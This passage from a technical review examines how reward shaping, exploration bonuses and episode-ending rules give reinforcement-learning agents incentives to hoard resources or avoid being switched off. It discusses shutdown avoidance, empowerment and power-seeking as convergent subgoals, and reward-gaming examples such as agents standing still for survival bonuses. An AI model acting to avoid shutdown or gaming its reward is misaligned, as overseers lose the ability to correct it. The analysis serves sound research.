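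Among the three parcel robots of the previous section, this control would identify the one that earns 3.6 for the battery, because without that reward it takes the direct route. The robot whose direct route really fails and the robot that wrongly believes its direct route fails would both still take the detour. So agents that still gather a resource without the shaping reward didn't need that reward to do it, but they could be acting on a mistake.

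Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, training an agent only on wins and losses. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scores 0, a scripted program scores about 100, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning roughly 80% of games. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254. The agent trained only on wins and losses learned much more slowly than one with shaped rewards, but it did learn to beat the scripted program consistently, which surprised Berner and colleagues. From watching its games, they thought it played less effectively at the start of a game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

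They don't report how much gold it gathered. Even if they had, the comparison would have been hard to interpret, because they also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. With no rewards along the way, an agent with the shorter horizon would have had almost nothing to learn from at the start of a game. But a longer horizon is itself a reason to invest in gold. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the horizon, they would also have needed an agent with the shaped reward and the one-hour horizon.

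A more recent agent plays the online strategy game Generals.io far better. Each player starts with a single base on a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base. Most of the map is hidden. Every 50 turns, each ordinary cell a player owns produces one unit of army. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units, but the castle then produces a unit every other turn. Land, castles and army are all resources in this game.

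In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with wins and losses as the only reward and without human games. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public server. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An agent could hardly win this often without taking territory and building an army, so the result is good evidence that agents learn to gather resources without being directly rewarded for it.

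Straka and colleagues also compared agents trained with and without a shaping reward, four of each. The shaping was potential-based and favoured having more army and land than the opponent. After 24 hours of training, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 points on the Elo scale, another measure of playing strength, and won 75% of games against the unshaped agents. After 48 hours the average lead had fallen to 90 points, with two of the four pairs level and the shaped agent still well ahead in the other two. Straka and colleagues suspect that the advantage would narrow further with more training, which is plausible because potential-based shaping doesn't change which strategies are best.

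All these comparisons measure skill. Straka and colleagues do not report whether the shaped agents held more land or larger armies than the unshaped ones, so the experiment shows how shaping affects skill but not how it affects resource gathering.

Simpler tasks can provide a more direct measure. In DoorKey, a small grid world, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. It can't succeed without the key, so it picks up the key at least as often as it succeeds. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found that agents with no shaping reward succeeded 99.8% of the time on a five-by-five grid, so they had learned to pick up the key without being rewarded for it. Such an agent might still keep collecting keys after they stop being useful, as the earlier experiment with keys and boxes showed.

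### When the unshaped agent fails to learn

On an eight-by-eight grid, Wang and colleagues' agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with a shaping reward that a language model wrote and then revised using the results of trial runs. The unshaped agents hardly ever reached the goal, so they probably never learned what the key was for. That is a better explanation for any gap in key collection than the shaping reward for picking up keys, but someone who counted only keys might miss it. A drop in resource gathering when shaping is removed is therefore informative only if the unshaped agent has also learned the task.

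Making a task learnable without shaping the reward usually means changing something else. Straka and colleagues found that a random agent almost never captured a base on a full-sized map, so they started training with the two bases only two to six cells apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. This avoided rewarding the agent for land, but it also gave the agent early experience of games in which a quick attack mattered more than territory. An experiment on resource gathering would therefore have to put shaped and unshaped agents through the same stages, as the comparison of Generals.io agents did.

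Another option is to start from human games, but an agent that learns from people may copy their habits of gathering resources. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an earlier Generals.io agent on 16,320 games involving strong human players before letting it play against itself. If such an agent later captures castles without a shaping reward, it may have learned to do so from the human games.

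### When shaping changes what an agent learns

The same earlier agent shows that shaping can alter behaviour without changing which policy is optimal. Straka and Schmid used a potential that rose with the agent's land, army and castles relative to the opponent's. The unshaped agent soon settled into massing its army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The shaped agent built up a material advantage, avoided unnecessary risks and won 71.9% of games against the unshaped version.

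Comparing only these two agents doesn't establish why the shaped one gathered resources. It may have done so because it was rewarded for them, or because the shaping reward led it to discover that territory wins games, which the unshaped agent had not yet learned. The shaped agent's higher win rate fits the second explanation. The theorem doesn't rule that explanation out, because it concerns optimal policies and, as Bahrpeyma points out, doesn't determine what an agent learns in a limited time.

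If the original shaping reward is not potential-based, researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training a third group of agents with a potential-based reward for the same resource. This reward would still steer the agents towards the resource early on, but it would not change how much of it the best policy holds. If agents with the original reward kept hoarding while agents with the potential-based one stopped as they became more skilled, the original reward would be the more likely cause of the hoarding.

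### Habits that outlast the reward

Switching off the shaping reward during testing doesn't change how a trained agent behaves, because its policy doesn't use the reward to choose actions. Further training on the task reward may change its behaviour, but not always.

In one µRTS task in *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), the aim was to produce as many combat units as possible. Agents rewarded only for combat units produced almost none, while agents also rewarded for harvesting and building averaged 9.6. However, the shaped agents harvested every resource on the map before producing their first combat unit. Huang and Ontañón think they harvested first because the harvesting rewards were the easiest to find.

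They then trained a main agent on the task reward alone, while a helper trained on the shaped reward chose most of its actions at first. In one version, the helper's share of the actions began to fall after 800,000 steps and reached zero a million steps later. The main agent learned to harvest and produce combat units at the same time. It needed resources to produce those units, so harvesting was useful for the task, but harvesting all the map's resources first was a product of the shaping reward.

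In another version, the helper stayed in charge for two million steps and then withdrew gradually during the next seven million. The main agent also harvested everything first, although it had never received a reward for harvesting. It had apparently picked up the habit from the helper's actions. More training on the task reward might have removed the habit. But an experimenter who knew only the main agent's reward would probably have mistaken it for a strategy the agent had worked out for itself.

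In a harder task, agents had to defeat an enemy that acted randomly. Some shaped agents concentrated on harvesting resources and producing units, but the main agents with the longer period of guidance almost always learned to attack early with their workers. In one pair of recorded games, a shaped agent had built a much larger economy than it needed to win but still had not won after 6,000 time steps, while a guided agent was about to win after 440.

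Switching off the reward affects a planner that uses it to compare plans, but the result can mislead if the planner also relies on learned estimates of each state's value. If it learned those estimates when picking up a battery earned a plain reward, they may still favour states that lead to a battery. If it learned them under potential-based shaping, the estimates for states in which the robot holds the battery are instead too low by c, because they include the later loss of the potential.

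Suppose the robot whose direct route works only 60% of the time looks one step ahead and then relies on value estimates it learned with c = 4. If the experimenters delete the shaping term without correcting these estimates, the detour appears to be worth 8.1 − 0.9 × 4 = 4.5, against 5.4 for going direct. The robot leaves the battery behind, and the experimenters may conclude that it fetched batteries only for the shaping reward. To avoid this mistake, they have to retrain the value estimates on the task reward before testing the robot again.

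## Exploration bonuses that reward novelty, survival or control

A designer has to know that batteries matter before writing a shaping reward for them. When nobody knows what leads to the goal, designers often reward the agent for trying new things and hope it finds the goal along the way. The code for such an exploration bonus usually contains nothing about batteries or any other resource, but the bonus can still give the agent a reason to collect such resources.

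### Counting visits

The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a state. The agent keeps a count N(s) of its visits to each state s and receives a bonus such as β/√N(s), where β is a constant.

Exact positions and camera images almost never repeat, so designers have to group similar states before counting them. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues did this for a simulated room containing boxes and ramps in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They sorted every measurement, such as a box's position, into one of 30 bins, turned the bins into short random codes, and merged the codes of all objects of the same type. They then gave the agents a bonus of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the merged code had occurred.

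The variables included in the state determine what the agent seeks. If the state includes the positions of boxes, moving a box produces a new state, so the agent can earn more reward by pushing boxes around. If the state includes only the agent's own position, the agent earns more reward by visiting new areas.

Suppose the parcel robot's direct route never fails, so the battery is useless. Suppose also that the robot receives a bonus of 3/√n on its nth visit to the depot where it picks up the battery. It reaches the depot on the first step, so the bonus isn't discounted. The detour is worth 8.1 + 3/√n, compared with 9.0 for the direct route, so the robot fetches the battery whenever the bonus exceeds 0.9.

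| Visit to the depot | Bonus | Value of detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.000 | 11.100 | Detour |
| 4th | 1.500 | 9.600 | Detour |
| 11th | 0.905 | 9.005 | Detour |
| 12th | 0.866 | 8.966 | Direct |

If the robot plans each delivery separately, it fetches the useless battery 11 times and then ignores it. It keeps fetching the battery for longer when the detour sacrifices less reward. With a direct route that works 95% of the time, the detour lowers expected reward by only 0.45, and the robot makes 44 visits before it stops.

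A robot that fetches the battery because of a count bonus will stop as the battery becomes familiar. A robot with a fixed reward of 3.6 for the battery never stops fetching it, and neither does a robot whose direct route really fails 40% of the time. A robot that wrongly believes its direct route is unreliable may also stop, if it happens to try the route and learns that it works. Experimenters can distinguish this robot from the one with the count bonus by resetting the visit counts to zero without changing the world model. The robot with the count bonus will then fetch the battery another 11 times, while the one that has corrected its mistake will keep taking the direct route.

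### Predicting what comes next

A second kind of bonus, often called curiosity, rewards the agent for events that it fails to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compute it as follows:

1. The agent sees an observation x_t and takes an action a_t.
2. A neural network f predicts the main features of the next observation.
3. The next observation x_{t+1} arrives, and a second network φ extracts its actual features.
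4. The agent receives the squared error of the prediction, ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖², as its bonus.
5. The learning algorithm trains f on what happened, so a similar event usually brings a smaller bonus next time.

New areas bring large bonuses because f has not been trained on them. Objects can also bring large bonuses, since it is harder to predict how a box will slide and collide than to predict an empty floor. The bonus also depends on the choice of features. In one version, Burda and colleagues trained φ to help identify which action the agent had just taken. These features emphasise whatever the agent can immediately affect, which would include a box within its reach.

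Random network distillation rewards novelty without predicting the future. A network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers (64 in Baker and colleagues' version). A second network learns to reproduce the first network's output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the squared difference between their outputs. The second network does badly on states unlike those it has trained on, so the bonus measures how unfamiliar a state is. The agent can reach an unfamiliar state by pushing a box somewhere new or by walking into a new room.

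### Bonuses that need not fade

A curiosity bonus shrinks only if the network f can learn to predict the event. Suppose a lamp at the parcel robot's depot is on at random half the time, and the features represent it as 0 when off and 2 when on. The best possible prediction is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on every visit. This exceeds 0.9, so if nothing else surprises the robot, it will fetch the useless battery on every delivery forever. It would behave exactly like a robot with a fixed reward for batteries.

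Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random channels. Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze and gave their agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning to reach the goal, although some learned to reach it consistently with enough training. Burda and colleagues point out that even an event that isn't truly random stays surprising if f is too simple to learn the pattern, or if the agent can't see what determines the outcome.

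Count bonuses can also persist. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used a bonus of α/n in DoorKey, the grid world with a locked door, where n was the number of times the agent had visited a state during the current episode. A state consisted of the agent's position and whether it held the key, so picking up the key made every square count as new again. Because the counts restarted with each episode, the agents had an incentive throughout training to carry the key, separate from its use in opening the door.

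Random network distillation is less vulnerable to noise, but it can have a different lasting effect, drawing agents towards danger. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with this bonus actively seeking out danger in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls". The likely reason is that safe places become familiar first, while an agent seldom survives near a hazard long enough to get used to it. An exploration bonus can therefore make an agent more reckless as well as more careful.

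Even a bonus that shrinks may keep its influence. Burda and colleagues divided their curiosity bonus by a running estimate of how much its discounted total varied. If designers add a bonus scaled this way to a fixed task reward, it will keep roughly the same weight even as the unscaled bonus shrinks, provided it shrinks everywhere at the same rate. Experimenters who want to know whether the bonus fades therefore need to record it after scaling.

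### Rewarding an agent's influence over its future

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what happens to it. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) recounts, Klyubin and colleagues originally defined it in 2005 for a sequence of n actions chosen in advance:

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S_{t+n})

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the final state gives about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps.

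A robot that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a battery lets it reach 16, its empowerment rises to 4 bits. If someone switches the robot off, every action leads to the same state and its empowerment is 0. A robot that receives its empowerment as a bonus is therefore directly rewarded for holding the battery and staying switched on. The bonus doesn't fade, because a battery widens the robot's options as much the hundredth time as the first.

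Random events don't raise empowerment the way they raise curiosity. If a television changes channels regardless of what the agent does, the channel carries no information about the agent's actions. Resources also bring a bonus only if they make a difference within n steps, so with n = 3, a battery that makes no difference until the tenth step brings none.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) distinguishes empowerment from "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour instead of the maximum, and which researchers have used as a reward for reinforcement learning agents. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) attributes the appeal of such rewards to the intuition that agents do better on average, across many environments and rewards, if they keep their options open, and cites Turner and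 colleagues' work as a proof of this idea. The same reasoning underlies the claim that power is a convergent instrumental subgoal, so an agent with an empowerment bonus can't be used to test that claim, because its designers have already rewarded it for the behaviour being tested.

### Curious agents without a task

Burda and colleagues studied curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two 3D mazes. In most of these, curiosity was the agents' only reward, and the researchers used the game's score just to measure how well the agents played.

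Burda and colleagues also hid the ends of episodes from the learning algorithm, so that death was only a move back to the start of the game. An algorithm that knows when an episode ends normally assumes that no reward follows, which gives an agent that earns positive rewards while alive a reason to stay alive. They note that a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. If the algorithm had known when episodes ended, they could not have told how much of an agent's score came from curiosity.

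The agents still learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues argue that this happens because agents have seen the start of a game most often, so they can predict what happens there and earn little from going back. Suppose an agent reaches a part of the game where it earns a bonus of 1 per step. If it dies, it must spend 20 familiar steps earning nothing before it gets back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying alive is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and dying is worth 0.99²⁰ × 100, or about 82. The agent therefore has a reason to survive even though no term in its reward refers to survival.

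By the same reasoning, an agent that had fully explored its surroundings would have a reason to die if it restarted somewhere new. Experimenters could check the explanation by starting each new life in an unfamiliar place. If the agent then stopped avoiding death, it had probably been avoiding it because each restart returned it to a familiar place.

Such an agent avoids death because death interrupts its supply of surprises, so its survival is instrumental and a small example of the tendency Omohundro predicted. But survival serves the bonus rather than the task, so if an agent receives both a curiosity bonus and a task reward, its efforts to stay alive don't show that the task gave it a reason to survive.

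Agents trained on curiosity alone scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used the features trained to identify actions, and in 70% when they used random features. In Super Mario Bros., a curiosity-only agent trained with many parallel copies of the game found 11 levels and secret rooms, and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange their games so that players see new things as they progress. In Breakout, for instance, the pattern of bricks grows more complicated as the player knocks them out, and losing brings back the familiar full wall.

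Commercial games are poor places to look for instrumental behaviour in agents with a curiosity bonus, because useful acts and surprising acts so often coincide. They don't always coincide, and a few of Burda and colleagues' curious agents did worse than random play. In Pong, the agents kept the ball in play for longer and longer while their scores levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agents were maximising bounces, not points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the game software broke down.

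### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also learn to use objects without any such bonus. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment, one to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a space with three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, every hider received 1 if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 if they went too far outside the play area. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward.

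The agents went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb into the shelters using ramps.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.
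5. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking every box before building.

The agents received no reward for touching an object. Training did include a small term that favoured random actions, which might explain an occasional bump into a box but not the building of a shelter. The hiders started to lock the ramps away after a hundred million games, once the seekers had made ramps dangerous. A novelty bonus would have encouraged them to play with the ramps earlier, while the ramps were unfamiliar, and then lost its effect.

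In a variant of the game, hiders could also earn rewards for eating food, but only while all of them were hidden. They learned to build their shelters around the food. When Baker and colleagues let the food reappear over a wider area, the hiders ignored it and built a small shelter for themselves. The hiders changed where they built depending on what a shelter could achieve, which is good evidence that they built shelters as a means to an end.

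Simple measurements of object use would have been much less convincing, because agents also moved boxes when Baker and colleagues put them in a similar environment with only an exploration bonus and no game to play. Agents with a count bonus moved boxes the most when the count covered only the boxes' positions. They moved boxes substantially less when the count also included rotation and velocity, and when it included everything an agent could observe, probably because an agent could then reach new states more easily, for example by moving itself. Agents with random network distillation did slightly better than those with the full count.

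Moving a box therefore shows that an agent can move it, and suggests that something in training made this worthwhile. But to tell whether the agent wanted a shelter or a new arrangement of boxes, we have to look at how it uses the box and what makes it change its behaviour.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills carried over to other tasks. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek and trained them further on five new tasks, alongside agents that had started with a count bonus and agents with no earlier training:

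| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Lock four boxes in an unknown order | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than agents trained with a count bonus |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

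The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters for millions of games. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the rest of what the network had learned to be easily reused.

These results count against the idea that the agents had become generally competent with tools, but they are little evidence of why the agents used tools in the original game. Each test gives the agents a new reward and measures how quickly they learn to earn it. No test makes the boxes useless for hiding and then checks whether hiders still collect them.

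### Removing or separating the bonus

Experimenters can remove an exploration bonus and retrain, as they would with a shaping reward. But designers use exploration bonuses mostly where the task reward is too rare to learn from alone. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, Burda and colleagues' agents typically learned to reach the goal every time with a curiosity bonus, but never found it without one.

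As a compromise, designers can anneal the bonus, reducing it gradually from full strength to zero and then training on the task reward alone. Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried this in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must explore for a long time between rewards. They reduced the bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. If agents like these stopped collecting keys at the halfway point, it might be because they had forgotten how to play.

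Experimenters can also leave the bonus in place and keep separate records of the two rewards. Some algorithms already learn one value estimate for the task reward and another for the bonus, which makes it possible to see what each contributes to a decision. For the parcel robot on its first trip to the depot, the advantage of the detour breaks down like this:

| Battery | From deliveries | From the bonus | Total |
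|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | −0.9 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Useful | +2.7 | +3.0 | +5.7 |

Both robots take the detour, but only the second would take it for the sake of deliveries. This method can't distinguish a robot with a useful battery from one that wrongly believes its direct route fails, because both would show the same +2.7. The estimate for the task reward is also usually based on the agent's current policy, including any time it will later spend collecting bonuses, so it can differ from what an agent without the bonus could achieve.

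### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Another approach is to put the bonus into a potential-based form, which would let the agent explore without changing which policies are best for the task. The original theorem that guarantees this covers potentials that depend only on the state, so it does not cover novelty bonuses, which depend on what the agent has done before.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues avoid this by giving the bonus as usual, then subtracting all of it at the last step of the episode, after increasing each part to offset the discounting. If the parcel robot receives a bonus of 3 at step one and delivers at step three, it loses 3/0.9², or about 3.7, on delivery. Discounted back to step one, that loss is exactly 3, so the detour gains nothing overall.

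The guarantee requires that episodes end and that the bonus not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. Bonuses based on counts, curiosity and random network distillation meet the second condition, but Forbes and colleagues exclude most empowerment bonuses because these depend partly on future actions. Empowerment in its original form, the maximum E(s), depends only on the state and the dynamics, so designers who can calculate it exactly can use it as an ordinary potential, which is simpler. The robot then gains reward when its options widen and loses it when they narrow or the episode ends.

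In DoorKey, the conversion worked best when Forbes and colleagues also subtracted the average bonus from each bonus the agent received. With the strongest bonus they tried, after training, agents took an average of 62.0 steps to finish with the ordinary version and 51.2 with the converted version. This suggests that agents with the ordinary version were still making detours to collect bonuses. In the same setting, training failed when the converted bonus was used without subtracting the average, and also when there was no bonus.

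This conversion can produce very large penalties in longer games. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode leads to a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this conversion never earned any task reward. Subtracting each bonus one step later avoids the large penalty, but agents using that method still scored lower than agents with the ordinary bonus.

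Forbes, Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a method that changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter the agent's preference between actions. The method judges this using separate value estimates for the task and the bonus. All three versions scored higher on average than the ordinary bonus, but only one improvement was statistically significant. The guarantee assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

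The potential can also depend on the learner itself, for example on its value estimates or stored experience. Bahrpeyma warns that in that case, a proof about the combined system of learner and environment doesn't establish that the optimal policies of the original task are unchanged.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, identify a class of potentials for which the best policy under the combined reward eventually becomes nearly the best for the task. The potential may depend on everything the agent has experienced during training, but it must have an upper limit and never decrease. One example is the number of different places the agent has ever visited. Because such a potential can't keep rising by large amounts, its influence on the choice between policies eventually becomes arbitrarily small.

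One criticism of subtraction at the end of an episode is that information keeps its value after the episode ends. For example, a robot that has learned where the depot is can use that information on its next delivery.

Lidayan and colleagues tested their approach in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the goal. Agents with a plain bonus for their distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode and the bonus. Someone who saw only that these agents prolonged their episodes could have mistaken this for a general drive to survive. When the researchers instead used the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, as a potential, the agents learned to reach the goal sooner than agents with no bonus.

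Prediction error doesn't qualify as it stands, because it can fall as well as rise. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting curiosity into two potentials. One is a fixed model's error in each state, and the other is the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. A noisy television can't raise that accuracy indefinitely, and an agent gains nothing overall by staying in front of it.

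The guarantee takes effect only after enough training, which may take a long time. An agent tested before then may still be fetching batteries to earn the bonus.

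## Task rewards and episode rules that pay for resources or survival

An agent can earn reward for a resource even without a shaping reward or an exploration bonus. Sometimes the task reward itself covers the resource. The can-collecting robot, for example, recharged only because its task included a penalty for a flat battery. The rule for when an episode ends can also give an agent an incentive to stay alive, even if its reward function has no term for survival.

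### What an ending is worth

An agent receives no reward after its episode ends, so ending has a value of zero. Whether that is good or bad for the agent depends on the reward it would have received by continuing. If it receives 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, running forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. If it receives −1 per step, running forever has a value of −10, so it does better if it is switched off at once.

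The difference between 1 and −1 wouldn't matter if the agent ran forever regardless of its actions. Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. It also stays the best if all episodes have the same fixed length. But if the agent can influence the length, an episode of T steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which favors longer episodes when c is positive and shorter ones when it is negative.

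Suppose the parcel robot's direct route never fails and the episode ends on delivery. The robot can also drive around indefinitely or switch itself off before setting out.

| Constant added per step | Deliver directly | Drive around forever | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 0 |
| +1.2 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 0 |
| −5 | −0.5 | −50 | 0 |

With a constant of 0 or 1, the robot delivers the parcel. With −5, it switches itself off. With 1.2, it never delivers the parcel, because at every step, postponing the delivery by one more step gains more reward than it loses. The threshold for this is 10/9, or about 1.11.

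A planner with a learned world model must also learn to predict when episodes end. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on imagined experience. Its world model predicts each reward, along with a flag that is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The algorithm multiplies all later reward by this flag, so reward after an imagined death or shutdown doesn't count toward the total.

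Time limits need separate treatment because they are usually just a way to collect varied experience. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) compared an algorithm that treated the time limit as a real ending with one that still counted the estimated value of the state at the cutoff. The second did significantly better, particularly with two simulated animals that often reach the limit, one of which is a cheetah. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, the cheetah's episodes never terminate early and last 1,000 steps by default. Adding a reward of 5 for every step would therefore not change which way of running is best.

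### Bonuses for staying upright

Such a bonus makes a large difference when a simulated body's episode ends if it falls. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) gives the example of Humanoid-v1, in which an agent controls a simulated human body and should learn to walk. The agent earns 5 for each time step until it falls, plus a reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. It can earn almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 time steps.

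Other researchers had counted Humanoid agents as successful once their average reward reached 2,500 or 5,280. Mania and colleagues argue that such thresholds are not meaningful for locomotion, since an agent that never takes a step easily passes the lower one. Their own agents learned to stand still for a thousand time steps. The survival bonus discouraged them from trying movements that made them fall early, but they needed to try those movements to discover walking. Mania and colleagues therefore subtracted the bonus during training. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behavior and remedy in Humanoid-v2.

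An agent that stays upright in the original task collects a bonus for doing so, so its survival is not evidence of an instrumental subgoal. When Mania and colleagues used the original reward to evaluate agents trained without the bonus, the best averaged 11,600. The bonus can account for at most 5,000 of this, so at least 6,600 came from moving, and an agent could hardly earn that much if it fell early. During training, these agents received nothing for being upright, but a fall would have ended their reward for moving forward, so they stayed upright as a means of covering more ground.

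Agents don't always discover this. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested every version without the bonus. Those trained with a bonus of 1 did best by far. Those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced but never stepped forward, and those trained without one learned to fall forward. The walkers that fell would have earned more by staying upright, so they fell because they had not learned the task. The DoorKey agents that hardly ever reached the goal without shaping had the same problem.

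Survival bonuses are still in use. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, gives the agent a constant reward at every step to discourage it from ending episodes early and to keep its total reward positive. A positive total matters because locomotion rewards usually include penalties, and if these outweighed everything else, the best policy would be to fall over immediately. Competitive games can include similar terms. For simulated sumo, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) defines a reward that includes 5 for each step on which a humanoid's body is above a set height and −5 for each step on which it isn't. This rewards a wrestler for staying upright even when that doesn't help it win.

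### Reward sign in imitation learning

Designers can also create a survival bonus without intending to. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a written task reward. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that three common formulas for this reward have different side effects when episodes can end:

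- With −log(1 − D), the reward is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode.
- With log D, the reward is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as possible.
- With log D − log(1 − D), the reward can have either sign. Early in training it tends to be negative, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, and agents commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

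To show how strong the effect is, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5. With the first formula, the agent then received a reward of about 0.69 for every step, whatever it did. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot that must not fall, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, without having seen any demonstrations. Hopper's own score includes 1 for each step survived, so an agent that merely balances for a full episode of 1,000 steps would score about this much.

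The bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another policy goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The discriminator gives a reward of 0.3 each time the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, 0.477 for the last step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, because the expert never takes it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the route with the loop about 1.06. In a more realistic test, a robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. An agent with this reward failed completely to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 human demonstrations.

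Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to treat the ending as a state in which the agent remains forever, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. If the expert usually ends episodes, ending them becomes attractive to the agent. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the remedy turns a finite task into an endless one and requires changes to the environment. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises the more serious problem that the method doesn't distinguish between the ways an episode may end, only some of which complete the task. This would be a serious flaw in a study of shutdown, because the agent would see a delivered parcel, a crash and a press of the off switch as the same outcome.

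### Milestones in Minecraft and Crafter

Other tasks reward agents directly for obtaining specific resources. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. The agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items in an episode: logs, planks, sticks, cobblestone, iron ore, iron ingots, a crafting table, a furnace, wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health lost and regained 0.01 for each heart restored. An episode ended when the agent died or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes of play.

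Each of the ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond during training, but an agent could earn 11 of the 12 milestone rewards without finding any. By the end of training, the agents had an average return of 9.1 and found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. These results don't show that the agents had worked out that diamonds require pickaxes and pickaxes require wood.

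Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to obtain a diamond. With DreamerV3's discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward that far away is worth less than 10⁻³⁰ of its undiscounted value. The diamond reward is therefore too small to explain why an agent gathers its first log, but the rewards for the log itself and for the planks and sticks that soon follow can explain it.

The logs an agent collects after its first are better evidence of instrumental behavior, because only the first brings a reward. Hafner and colleagues note that the agent must collect some items several times to reach the next milestone. Gathering these unrewarded extras to make the next item is a modest instrumental subgoal, but it doesn't show that agents with other goals would gather the same items. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a sequence of prompts guides the successor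 agent through the intermediate tasks when it plays, so its tool-making may be partly a response to those prompts.

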